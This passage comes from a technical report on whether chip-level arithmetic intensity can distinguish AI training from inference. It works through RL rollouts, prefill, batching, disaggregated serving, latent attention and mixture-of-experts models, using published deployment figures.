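The length of the answers explains much of the spread. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model went through a short first stage of RL in which training took 41% of the time and generation took 23%. In the second stage, when the model's reasoning had grown longer, generation took 87% of a typical step. The second stage used 1,697 chip-hours for the project's two models together, compared with 327 for all the continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. These figures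 exclude the models' original pretraining, because the project started from existing models.

These are shares of time, and in many such systems the same chips switch between generating and training, so an inspector who watched one for long enough would see both. Large operators can run the two on separate chips. Reflection AI ran RL on about 10,500 chips, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating for every one that trained. At those ratios, 80 to 84% of the chips were generating, and they ran no backward passes while doing so.

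To an inspector, a chip generating rollouts would look much like one running a commercial service. Reflection AI ran SGLang, a standard program for serving models to users, and its model mostly worked through long tasks with software tools, as a customer's coding assistant would. Gholipour and colleagues also note that rollouts run on the same inference engines as deployed models.

The ratio on these chips would sometimes be high. The model has to process each tool result before it can continue, and after a weight update it has to recompute the whole conversation with the new weights. Through much of the run, Reflection AI's chips took in more fresh input tokens than they generated, even though they reused over 94% of earlier context from the cache. They processed input in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens, which is enough to be compute-bound. So the chips would show bursts of high intensity among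 long periods of decode, as would a busy service for software agents.

Shrinking batches and idle time might distinguish chips generating answers for training from chips serving the public. When a system waits for every answer before training, the batch shrinks towards the end. In *EfficientRollout*'s test with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, half the requests had finished after 10 seconds and 99% after 30, but the last one took about 123. For most of that time the chips were decoding only a handful of requests, so the intensity would have fallen towards the single-user value. A public service fills the gaps with new requests. In *History Rhymes*'s measurements, the chip that finished earliest was idle for about 76% of the generating phase. Asynchronous systems such as Reflection AI's start new answers as old ones finish, which should mostly remove the pattern.

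The other habit is harder to drop, because the generating chips have to receive new weights every time the model changes. Reflection AI's generating chips pulled them over the network from the training chips' memory, and sometimes from each other. Beam's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A service for customers also loads new weights occasionally, but it doesn't need to do so throughout the day. Arithmetic intensity doesn't reveal these transfers, though a verifier who could watch the network might notice them.

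### Inference that produces training data

Operators also use inference to write or clean up training text before training starts. Reflection AI used a model that reads page images to convert scanned documents into text, with each page as a separate inference request. It ran the model on H100s, H200s and other chips through vLLM, another standard serving program. The company later trained Beam partly on answers sampled from two specialised versions of the same model.

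This work serves training, but the chips run the same kind of computation as they would for a business digitising its archive. Unlike RL, it doesn't need fresh weights during the job, and the operator can finish it in another building weeks before the training run. To count it as training, a verifier would need to know where the output went.

### Which stages show the sign

Beam's history shows how these kinds of work combine to make one model. Reflection AI doesn't report arithmetic intensity, so the last column follows from the calculations above.

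| Stage | Chips and duration | Main work | Compute-bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6,144 for 21.9 days | Forward and backward passes | Yes, apart from updates and waiting |
| Midtraining | Chip count not given, about 4 days | The same, on longer texts | Yes, with more idle time |
| RL, training chips | Up to 1,920 for about 4 weeks | Forward and backward passes on finished answers | Yes |
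| RL, generating chips | Up to 8,576 for about 4 weeks | Decode, with bursts of input processing | Mostly not |
| Document conversion | Not given | Inference on page images | Depends on the batch, as for any service |

Pretraining took about 135,000 chip-days. If all 10,500 chips ran for the whole four weeks, RL took about 294,000, and the generating chips accounted for about 240,000 of those, more than half of the chip time in the two stages combined. Their share of the calculations would probably be much smaller, since decode does little arithmetic per second. An inspector who sorted chips by arithmetic intensity could have found the pretraining run, but would probably have classified most of the chips in the RL run as inference.

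## Does reading the prompt look like training?

The whole prompt is available before processing starts, as training text is, so the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in one pass, using the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass of training.

With d = 8,192, one byte per number and 4,000 tokens per pass, the intensity formula gives:

8,000 / (1 + 8,000/8,192) ≈ 4,050 FLOP per byte

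That is nearly ten times the H200's machine balance of 412, from a single request. For a 70-billion-weight model, the H200 would need 0.28 seconds at its 8-bit peak to do the arithmetic and 0.015 seconds to read the weights. The arithmetic starts to take longer than reading the weights at about 217 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Real chips need somewhat longer prompts, but not much longer. Agrawal and colleagues found that a single 512-token prompt saturated their A6000.

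Attention is also compute-bound in prefill, because thousands of tokens need the same keys and values and the chip can use each number many times after loading it.

Raising the threshold wouldn't let a verifier tell prefill from training, because prefill usually has the higher ratio. Calculated as in the earlier table of training steps, a training step on 4,000 tokens averages about 600 FLOP per byte with 16-bit numbers, while prefill of the same text averages about 2,000. The training step's average is lower because it includes the Adam update. Larger training steps get closer to prefill but stay below it, because their forward and backward multiplications have the same intensity as prefill and the update can only lower the average.

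### Servers that mix prompts and answers

Many services run both phases on the same chip. Under continuous batching, requests join the batch when they arrive and leave when they finish, so the chip alternates between prefill for new requests and decode for the others. *DualScale* (2026) describes how one long prompt can delay the next token for all the other requests.

Suppose an H200 handles 32 requests to Llama 3-70B at 8 bits, each with a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. Prefill for all 32 prompts takes about 9.1 seconds at peak speed, leaving out the attention arithmetic. Decoding the 32 answers together then takes about 9.7 seconds at full memory bandwidth, so prefill takes 48% of the total time.

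The chip does about 20 quadrillion operations and moves 51 trillion bytes, so it averages about 400 FLOP per byte, almost exactly its machine balance. With 250-token answers the average rises to about 700, and with 1,000-token answers it falls to about 230. An inspector who averaged over a minute would therefore classify this inference server as compute-bound or memory-bound depending on the length of its answers. Readings taken every second would show it switching between the two.

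Chunked prefill removes much of the switching. Agrawal and colleagues proposed cutting each prompt into equal pieces and processing one piece in the same pass as the next token for every ongoing answer. This avoids the long stalls, and generating the answer tokens takes little extra time because they share a read of the weights with the prompt.

If the H200 in the example decodes 32 requests with 4,000 tokens of context each, a pass takes about 19 milliseconds and has an intensity of about 53 FLOP per byte. Adding a 512-token piece of a new prompt lengthens the pass to about 40 milliseconds and raises the intensity to about 790. The chip still produces one token per request per pass, but its intensity has risen from an eighth of the machine balance to nearly twice it.

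The effect lasts only while there are prompts to process. The 32 prompts in the example would fill 250 pieces, enough for half of the 500 decode steps. A service with longer prompts or shorter answers could have a piece for every step, and its chips would look compute-bound all the time.

### Separate machines for prompts

Large services increasingly avoid the conflict by running each phase on its own machines. In disaggregated serving, a prefill machine processes the prompt and sends the resulting key-value cache over the network to a decode machine, which writes the answer. *Prorsa* (2026) traces the approach to two groups' work in 2024. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lists their systems, Splitwise and DistServe, among the standard designs. An operator can choose different chips for each phase and add machines to whichever phase is short of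 capacity.

*Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls disaggregation the industry standard. It reports that all the major serving programs support it and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and Google's Gemini use it at production scale. The separation isn't always strict. The system in *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* sends pieces of some prompts to decode machines, because their arithmetic units are mostly idle. But a chip in a prefill pool may do only compute-bound inference.

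Chip makers have started to design for the split. In 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts. According to the online notes *rubin cpx*, it used cheaper and slower memory than NVIDIA's other data-centre chips because prefill doesn't need the bandwidth. Its future is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reports that NVIDIA left it out of its main presentation in March 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports that NVIDIA denies cancelling it, and that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects a version with faster memory in early 2027. Kuo says NVIDIA recommends one CPX for each ordinary Rubin chip, so half the chips in such an installation would be for prefill.

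Other companies have built special hardware for decode and left prefill to ordinary GPUs:

- Cerebras, whose chips keep the weights in on-chip memory, has a service in production that uses AMD GPUs for prefill and its own systems for decode, according to Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference*.
- Cerebras and NVIDIA then announced a similar system that uses NVIDIA's GB300 for prefill.
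- Intel and SambaNova have demonstrated a system with Intel's D-Series GPUs for prefill and SambaNova's chips for decode, as reported by Peddie (2026), in *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads*.

The Intel chip peaks at 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and has 1.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* (2026). If that peak applies to dense matrices, the chip's machine balance is about 867 FLOP per byte, twice the H200's, and a prompt of about 485 tokens is enough to make it compute-bound.

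These systems move decode, the low-intensity part of inference, off the GPUs, so an inspector who monitored only the GPUs would see no decode. The Cerebras system uses the same GPU model that Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam. Cerebras says operators can move the NVIDIA GPUs between prompt processing and other workloads as demand changes, so an inspector cannot tell what the GPUs are doing just from the hardware in a building.

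### How much text services read and write

The number of chips doing prefill depends on how much text a service reads for each token it writes. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares request records (traces) from several kinds of service. The average input was about 900 tokens for one company's programming interface, 2,300 for its chat service and 3,600 for a service that looks up documents before answering, all well above 217. Coding agents, which are programs that let a model edit files and run commands over many steps, averaged 154,000 tokens.

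An agent sends the whole conversation with every call, so most of each prompt is identical to the previous one. With prompt caching, the server keeps the key-value cache from the earlier call and processes only the tokens after the cached part. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied more than 121 million model calls in Microsoft's office products. They warn that input length shows how much cache a service has to hold, not how much prefill it computes. The cache supplied 80% of input tokens for a research agent but only 27% for ordinary chat.

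The saving also depends on how the operator routes requests. When the research agent's next call went to a different installation of the same model in the same region, the average share of the prompt that came from the cache fell from 89% to 29%. Two operators with the same customers could therefore do very different amounts of prefill.

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The models took in 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of 294 to 1. Caching covered 95.7% of the input, leaving 2.34 billion tokens to process, or 12.5 for each token written.

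Caching reduces the amount of prefill but doesn't make it memory-bound. In the median step, the model read 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new ones and wrote 214. For 875 tokens, the formula gives about 1,440 FLOP per byte. Three-quarters of the steps had at least 384 new tokens, and for 384 the formula gives about 700.

Much of the prefill also came in very long stretches. Steps with 10,000 or more new tokens were rare but accounted for over 70% of the tokens processed. Many happened because a developer had paused long enough for the server to discard the cache, so the model had to reread the conversation. When Claude Code had almost nothing in the cache, the median step processed 78,000 tokens. On a 70-billion-weight model, that would keep an H200's arithmetic units busy for at least 5.5 seconds, longer than many training steps.

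### How DeepSeek's chips divided their time

DeepSeek has published enough figures to estimate how a large service splits its chips. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's account, covers 24 hours in February 2025. The service took in 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and wrote 168 billion. It used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China.

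The overview gives average speeds of 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and 14,800 output tokens per second. It describes these as speeds per H800, but the totals fit only if they are per machine:

- Prefill: 608 billion / 73,700 = 8.25 million machine-seconds, or about 95 machines for a day
- Decode: 168 billion / 14,800 = 11.4 million machine-seconds, or about 131 machines for a day

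The sum is almost exactly the reported average. So the machines spent about 42% of their time on prefill, even though the cache had removed more than half of the prefill work.

In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), the SGLang team ran DeepSeek's model with separate prefill and decode machines. With 2,000-token prompts, each machine of eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill or generated 22,300 output tokens per second in decode. At those speeds, DeepSeek's uncached traffic would have needed roughly 40% of the machines for prefill. The two phases would need equal numbers of machines if a service processed about 2.3 uncached input tokens for each token it generated.

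The table applies the same speeds to other services. Its two company deployments of coding agents come from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). One used Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the other ran a GLM model on the company's own hardware.

| Service | Input tokens per output token | Input from the cache | New input tokens per output token | Prefill share of machines at LMSYS's speeds |
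|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat and programming interface | 3.6 | 56% | 1.6 | 40% |
| Coding agent on Claude Opus | 758 | 99.3% | 5.3 | 69% |
| Microsoft's research agent | 52 | 80% | 10 | 81% |
| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | 294 | 96% | 12.5 | 84% |
| Coding agent on the company's own GLM | 178 | 86% | 24 | 91% |

The last column is probably too high for the agents. Their contexts are far longer than 2,000 tokens, which slows both phases, but probably slows decode more because the chip has to read each request's long cache for every token it writes.

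Industry estimates disagree. Kuo estimates that prefill makes up more than half of today's inference load. Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026) reports that decode took 75 to 97% of inference time in six configurations that SambaNova analysed, but SambaNova sells decode chips and could choose the configurations. DeepSeek's 42% is the most reliable of these figures because it comes from a full day of real traffic, though from before coding agents were common.

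### Inference that writes nothing

Some inference has no decode phase. A model can answer a yes-or-no question by producing a probability for each of the two words, which takes a single pass over the prompt. *PrefillOnly* (2025) gives the example of a recommendation service that selects 50 posts with a simpler method and then asks a language model whether the user would like each one.

LinkedIn does this in its job and people search. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes how a language model scores hundreds to thousands of candidates for each search. The model reads a description of the search and of each candidate and outputs a score, and the system immediately discards the key-value cache. In a test of its software, LinkedIn used 150 tokens per candidate and 50 candidates at a time, so each read of the weights served about 7,500 tokens, not counting the search description.

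Classifiers that check messages for abuse and embedding models that turn documents into vectors for a search engine work in much the same way as prompt processing. The closest to training is software that scores a passage by the probability the model assigns to each word, for example to filter a collection of documents. It runs the whole forward pass of training, including the loss, without the backward pass.

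Some of these jobs may not be compute-bound. Many of the models are small, and at 16 bits a model with a width of 512 could not exceed 256 FLOP per byte unless its token vectors stayed in on-chip memory. That is below the H100's balance of 295 FLOP per byte at the same precision.

### How many honest chips the rule would flag

An inspector who treated every compute-bound chip as a training chip would have flagged about 760 of DeepSeek's roughly 1,800 chips on that day in February 2025, if its prefill machines were compute-bound while they worked. All of the flagged chips were serving customers.

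The false alarm rate would probably be higher for a service that mainly runs coding agents. It could be close to 100% for chips that only score text with a large model, and near zero for chips that only decode in small batches. These rates are estimated from token counts and processing speeds, because none of these operators reports the arithmetic intensity of its chips.

Network traffic could help show that a chip in a prefill pool isn't training, because the chip has to send its key-value cache to a decode machine. For Llama 3-70B at 8 bits, a 4,000-token prompt produces about 0.66 gigabytes of cache. An H200 processing such prompts continuously would send about 2.3 gigabytes per second, and each transfer would go to a machine that then generated an answer. Training chips instead exchange gradients with one another.

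Chips that only score text would fail this test because they have no cache to send, but chips used for a training run could pass it. *Prorsa* applies the same split to reinforcement learning, with one set of chips reading the prompts and another writing the rollouts.

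## How far do large batches move decoding towards the training regime?

Decode has very low arithmetic intensity when a chip serves one user, but a server can decode many requests together. With 100 users waiting for their next token, N is 100 instead of 1.

NVIDIA advises developers who want maximum throughput to move their workload into the compute-bound region, and it calls a larger batch a straightforward way to raise the number of operations per byte. An inference service that reached that region would exceed the threshold meant to identify training.

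### The critical batch size

For the 70-billion-weight model on an H200 with 8-bit weights, reading the weights takes 14.6 milliseconds per step, however many requests are in the batch. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds per request, so the total arithmetic time equals the reading time at about 206 requests, which is the critical batch size.

In general, the weight multiplications reach the machine balance when 2N/b = P/B, so:

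critical batch size = (b/2) × (P/B)

For the H200 this gives 206 requests at either 8 or 16 bits, because halving b doubles the balance if the chip stores and calculates in the same format. For the H100, Singh calculates about 295 requests from 16-bit figures, and the online notes *How fast can an LLM go?* give the same number from 8-bit figures. The size of the model doesn't affect the result either, because a larger model increases the arithmetic and the reading in the same proportion.

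The earlier figure of 217 for the H200 is slightly higher because it includes the traffic in token vectors. JAX's *All About Transformer Inference*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, leaves that traffic out on the grounds that batches rarely exceed 500 while the matrices are more than 10,000 numbers wide.

Considering only the weights, adding users up to the critical batch size does not slow decoding. The H200 could give one user 69 tokens per second, or 206 users 69 tokens per second each, about 14,100 in total. Beyond 206, the total stops growing and each new user slows down the others. An operator therefore has little reason to go far past the critical batch size, whereas a training step with 8,192 tokens has an arithmetic intensity several times the machine balance.

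### Each request brings its own cache

The key-value caches limit batching because the chip has to read every request's cache at every step, and all the caches have to fit in memory alongside the weights.

Suppose an H200 serves Llama 3-70B with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, and each request has 4,000 tokens of context. The weights take up 70 of the chip's 141 gigabytes, which leaves 71 for the cache. Each token of context needs 163,840 cached numbers, so one request needs 1.31 gigabytes and 54 requests fit.

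For n requests with s tokens each, W weights and c cached numbers per token, the average intensity is:

intensity = n(2W + 16cs) / (W + 2csn)

The 16 is the number of operations this model's grouped-query attention does per cached number. With 54 requests, the chip does 8.1 trillion operations and reads 141 billion bytes in each step. That is 58 FLOP per byte, or about 14% of the machine balance, so the chip reaches at most about 14% of its peak. Although the number format cancels out of the critical batch size, storing the cache in 8 bits would let 108 requests fit and double the ratio to 115.

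Spreading the model over several chips makes room for larger batches. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and the weights still take up only 70, so 807 requests with 4,000 tokens each would fit. That is almost four times the critical batch size, but the average intensity rises only to 108 because cache reads grow in proportion to the number of requests. As n grows without limit, the average intensity approaches W/(cs) + 8, or about 115 for these contexts, so no number of chips would bring this service up to 412.

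The limit depends heavily on context length. The table assumes requests fill all the available memory, which real software can't quite achieve because it needs some working space.

| Tokens of context per request | Requests on one H200 | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Requests on eight H200s | Intensity (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 433 | 434 | 6,457 | 809 |
| 1,000 | 216 | 219 | 3,228 | 408 |
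| 4,000 | 54 | 58 | 807 | 108 |
| 16,000 | 13 | 17 | 201 | 33 |
| 32,000 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

With 500 tokens of context, decode rises above the H200's line even on a single chip, but with 32,000 tokens it stays far below the line even on eight. The request records described earlier averaged about 900 input tokens for one company's API and 154,000 for coding agents, so honest services fall on both sides of the line.

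These averages combine two kinds of work. With 807 requests on eight chips, the weight multiplications are compute-bound and take about 7 milliseconds of each step, while reading the caches takes about 28. Each chip alternates between the two in each of the model's 80 layers, switching every fraction of a millisecond. An inspector would probably see only the average and classify the service as memory-bound.

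Users' need for fast responses also limits the batch size. An H200 needs 29 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, so a chip full of requests can give each user at most 34 tokens per second, half the speed a user would get alone. Some customers pay for faster output. *PAPI* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) cites a server whose memory could hold 854 requests at once, but which could decode only 22 together if every token had to arrive within 30 milliseconds. Longer requests also reduce the batch size. In another of the paper's examples, a system with 640 gigabytes of memory could hold 282 requests with 128 tokens of input and 128 of output, but only 18 with 2,048 of each.

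### What happens in practice

He and colleagues also placed the weight layers and attention layers of OPT-30B, a 30-billion-weight model, on the roofline of an NVIDIA A100 while varying the batch from 4 to 128 requests. Both were memory-bound with 4, 8 or 16 requests. Above 32, the weight layers became compute-bound. Attention stayed memory-bound at every batch size, and its intensity didn't change.

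Thirty-two requests is far fewer than the formula suggests for this chip, which has a machine balance of 161 at 16 bits. The difference comes from speculative decoding. The researchers used a speculation length of 8, so each request contributed eight tokens to a pass. Sixteen requests gave 128 tokens, below the machine balance, and 32 gave 256, above it. Without speculation, reaching the machine balance would take about 161 requests. The formula also agrees with the reported intensity for 4 requests, giving 32 FLOP per byte for 32 tokens against the reported 31.7.

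He and colleagues point out that the batch size in a real service changes constantly as requests arrive and finish and as the operator adjusts settings. The weight layers may therefore cross the line in either direction while the chip serves the same model to the same customers.

Another measurement puts the crossing much lower. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) compares how close the arithmetic units and the memory system each come to their own peak, which is a proxy rather than arithmetic intensity itself. Its tests used at most eight requests, and no weight multiplication in decode crossed over. Extending the trend in a straight line puts the crossing at 25 to 49 requests, far beyond the tested range, whereas the chip's machine balance implies more than 200. Ma and colleagues found that padding keeps the arithmetic units busy with useless work in small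 batches, which may also make the trend start too high.

The same paper concludes that weight multiplications stay memory-bound in production, because services with response-time targets rarely decode 25 or more requests together. Singh's normal range of 32 to 256 is for services that aim for high throughput, so both may be right for different customers. Ho and colleagues found a similar range on a single B200. When they filled about 80% of the memory set aside for caches with long-document tasks, they could fit 9 to 54 requests for Gemma-4-31B and 10 to 111 for Qwen-3.6-27B. These batches are all well below the B200's critical batch size of 281.

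A larger batch doesn't always keep the chip busy. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured decode at 32 tokens per pass with 16-bit weights, which gives 32 FLOP per byte and should favour chips with fast memory. The H100 was slower than the L40S, despite having more than twice the memory bandwidth. According to the paper, such small multiplications don't give the H100's many processor blocks enough parallel work. Only the output layer, which is 128,256 numbers wide, kept them occupied.

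Few measurements exist for very large batches. *SLIM* (2026) notes that several studies point to cache transfers as the main bottleneck there, but that researchers have paid little attention to large batches with long contexts.

### Latent attention

The cache keeps Llama's ratio down, so a model with a smaller cache, or one that does more arithmetic on each cached number, should get closer to the line. DeepSeek's models do both by using multi-head latent attention. *NVFP4-MLA* lists Kimi-K3 and LongCat-Flash among the other open models that use it in some or all of their layers.

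Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token, shared by all the heads, instead of separate keys and values for each head. In DeepSeek-R1, each layer has 128 heads and stores 512 numbers per token for the shared vector, plus 64 that carry the token's position. Ordinary multi-head attention with the same heads would store 32,768.

A head needs keys and values, so it has to decompress the vector by multiplying it by a matrix. Doing this for every earlier token at every step would be very expensive, but the software can regroup the calculation. If q is the head's query, c the compressed vector of an earlier token and W the matrix that turns c into a key, then:

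q(cW)ᵀ = (qWᵀ)cᵀ

On the left, the chip decompresses every earlier token. On the right, it multiplies the query by Wᵀ once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (Figliolia, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) explains that the matrix for the values can likewise move into the output step, but that this helps only in decode. In training and prefill, latent attention needs about as much arithmetic as ordinary attention, or slightly more.

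For each earlier token in one layer, the chip now does the following work, according to the formulas in *NVFP4-MLA*:

- Scoring: 128 heads × 576 numbers × 2 operations = 147,456 operations
- Weighted sum: 128 heads × 512 numbers × 2 operations = 131,072 operations

That makes 278,528 operations on 576 cached numbers, or about 484 per number. The paper's grouped-query reference also has 128 heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values, and does 32 operations per number. Latent attention does 4.25 times as much arithmetic and reads about 3.6 times fewer numbers, which together account for the 15-fold difference.

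With an 8-bit cache, latent attention has an intensity of 484 FLOP per byte, above the H200's balance of 412. This intensity doesn't depend on batch size or conversation length, so on the H200 latent attention is compute-bound even for a single user, although reading the weights for that user is memory-bound. On the H100, which has a balance of 591, latent attention is slightly memory-bound. On NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip, which has a balance of 911, it is memory-bound unless each request contributes several tokens to a pass.

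*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) claims that latent attention has over 100 times the intensity of ordinary multi-head attention. At 16 bits, it calculates about 1 FLOP per byte for ordinary attention and about 100 for latent attention, or 200 if the software loads each cached vector once and uses it for both scoring and summing. These numbers are lower than 484 partly because 16-bit numbers take twice the space of 8-bit ones, and partly because the paper also counts the traffic in attention scores. The claim holds for ordinary attention, but most recent models already used grouped-query attention, and latent attention's intensity is closer to 15 times that of grouped-query attention.

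The software also has to do the regrouping. Without regrouping, the scoring step has an intensity of about 1 by the paper's calculation, the same as ordinary attention. Splitting the heads of one request across eight chips would cut the ratio by a factor of eight, because every chip would still read the whole shared cache. Operators avoid this by giving each chip complete requests. Two companies serving the same DeepSeek model could therefore show very different ratios.

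Chips do get much of this speed in practice. In *AMLA*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) timed the latent attention step with 96 requests on Huawei's Ascend 910 and on a GPU with the H100's specifications. The GPU ran at 33% of its 16-bit peak with 1,024 tokens of context and 58% with 16,384, while the Ascend chip reached 41% and 75%. With two tokens per request in each pass, the best results were 67% on the GPU and 87% on the Ascend. These figures cover only the attention step, not a whole model, but that is the step batching cannot help.

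A smaller cache also lets more requests fit in memory. At 16 bits, DeepSeek-R1 stores about 70 kilobytes per token of context, while Llama 3-70B stores 328. Some newer models read only part of what they store. At each step, they scan a small index of the cache and then read a limited number of entries. Ho and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads about 650 bytes per token of context at each step, out of roughly 5,000 stored.

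Reading only part of the cache could undo much of the effect of long contexts. For a context of 128,000 tokens on a B200, Ho and colleagues estimate that attention takes 95% of a decode step for Qwen-3.6-27B, which reads its whole cache, but only 20% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their figures imply that weight multiplications would take about three-quarters of V4-Pro's step. They assume batches large enough to make those multiplications compute-bound, which is harder to achieve for models like V4-Pro than for Llama.

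### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek's models are also mixtures of experts. In DeepSeek-R1, each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an average expert receives one token for every 32 requests. A batch of 206 requests, the critical size for a dense model on an H200, would therefore give an average expert only about 6 tokens per read of its weights. Raising that to 206 tokens would take a batch of about 6,600 requests (206 × 32).

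One chip couldn't hold that many, but several chips can pool their requests. Suppose 32 H200s each handle 206 requests. If every chip had its own copy of all the experts, each copy of an expert would receive about 6 tokens per pass. The operator can instead put a 32nd of the experts on each chip and send every token to the chips that hold its experts. Each expert then receives 206 tokens. Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic but reads a 32nd as many expert weights. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* argues that this restores the ratio of a dense model. Adding chips doesn't change the total number of requests needed, but it provides more memory for caches.

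The paper tests the idea by simulating 32 B200s, with 8,192 tokens of context per request and 16-bit numbers. The table compares the number of requests that fit in memory with the number needed to reach the B200's balance, calculated from the paper's formula. GPT-3 is an older dense model, and Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to one expert out of 128.

| Model | Requests that fit | Requests needed | Share of the needed batch |
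|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 124 | 1,125 | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3,328 | 36,000 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7,360 | 9,000 | 82% |

With 8-bit weights, DeepSeek-R1 has enough free memory to reach the full 9,000, because its small cache leaves room for the very large batch that its experts need. But mixture-of-experts models aren't compute-bound in general. Maverick gets no closer than GPT-3, because it spreads its tokens over so many experts and has a larger cache.

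A rough calculation for the whole model gives the same answer. Suppose 32 H200s decode 6,592 requests to DeepSeek-R1 with 4,000 tokens of context each, and store everything in 8 bits. Each new token takes 74 billion operations for the 37 billion weights in use and another 68 billion for attention to the cache. Each step reads about 1,025 gigabytes of weights, including a copy of the attention weights on every chip, and about 927 gigabytes of caches. That averages about 480 FLOP per byte, above the H200's 412, so a group of chips that only decoded, one token at a time, would be compute-bound.

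According to the paper's simulations, real systems will fall short of this for two reasons. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so the busiest are compute-bound while the rest are limited by memory. The tokens also must travel between chips, once to the experts and once back, in nearly every layer. With 128 requests per chip, each exchange takes 18 microseconds over NVIDIA's fast links and 152 over an ordinary data-centre network. Over about 60 layers, that adds up to 2 milliseconds per token on the fast links and 18 on the ordinary network, so an operator needs fast links to pool experts and still answer quickly.

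Reflection AI sent tokens between chips in the same way when it trained Beam. An inspector who saw constant heavy traffic within a group of chips could not conclude from that alone that the chips were training a model.

### Generation without a deadline

Many inference jobs have nobody waiting for each reply, such as summarising an archive, labelling a million customer messages or writing synthetic training text overnight. Some providers sell a batch service for these jobs, where customers submit many requests at once and collect the answers later. The online notes *Inference Arithmetic* explain that this is cheaper because the provider can accumulate requests and run much larger batches. A service with users waiting can't keep enlarging its batch without slowing down every reply.

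The eight H200s in the earlier table could decode 6,457 requests at once, with 500 tokens of context each. A step would take about 85 milliseconds, so each request would receive about 12 tokens per second. That is slow for a chat, but speed matters little when processing an archive. The intensity would be about 809 FLOP per byte, twice the machine balance, so a chip generating short texts offline would look compute-bound throughout the job.

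Memory still limits decoding when there is no deadline. An offline job summarizing 32,000-token reports with Llama 3-70B would still decode at about 20 FLOP per byte on the same eight chips, because the caches would fill the memory and the chips would have to read all of them. The prompts would add long stretches of compute-bound prefill.

Published figures for real systems measure speed rather than intensity. *Inference Arithmetic* reports that Llama 70B systems in the InferenceMAX benchmark reach 20 to 50% of their theoretical throughput. Ho and colleagues cite 33 to 40% of peak arithmetic speed as the best published result for large-batch decoding, though that result dates from 2023.

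The SGLang team's 2025 test of DeepSeek's model provides a more recent estimate. Counting 74 billion operations per token for the weights, the measured decode speed works out to 21% of the H100s' 16-bit peak, or half that share if they calculated in 8 bits. DeepSeek's own service, with real customers, comes to 14% on the same basis. Neither figure includes attention, which would add about 9 percentage points at 16 bits for the SGLang test's 2,000-token prompts.

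Reflection AI, which also left attention out of its count, reported 21% for pretraining Beam. The arithmetic units in the SGLang team's decode machines were therefore about as busy as those in a large training run, and more than 40 times as busy as those in a chip answering a single user.

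## What does producing several tokens per pass change?

A larger batch raises arithmetic intensity by putting more users' tokens into each pass. A server can also put several tokens from the same user into one pass by guessing them first, which is called speculative decoding. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 2022 paper by Ge and colleagues and two 2023 papers, one by Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues and the other by Charlie Chen and colleagues.

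### Guessing and checking

One round of speculative decoding has four steps:

1. A cheap program, the drafter, proposes the next k tokens.
2. The main model processes the last confirmed token and the k proposals in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities for the next token at k + 1 positions.
3. The server goes through the proposals from left to right and accepts or rejects each one. At the first rejection it discards that token and everything after it, and the main model supplies a replacement.
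4. If all k proposals survive, the last position provides one extra token.

A pass therefore yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens. The main model can check the proposed tokens in parallel, just as it reads a prompt in parallel, because they all exist before the pass begins.

If the drafter gives a token x the probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the server accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Suppose the drafter chooses "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the main model would choose them 60% and 40% of the time. The server accepts three out of four proposals of "the", so it outputs "the" 60% of the time. It always accepts "a". In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "the" and draws a replacement from the tokens that the drafter proposed too rarely, here only "a". The output is therefore 60% "the" and 40% "a", the same as if the main model had written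 the text alone.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that speculative decoding's outputs still differ somewhat from those of ordinary decoding in practice, but that ordinary decoding's outputs also vary when the batch size changes. They attribute both differences to rounding and the order in which the chip does its calculations.

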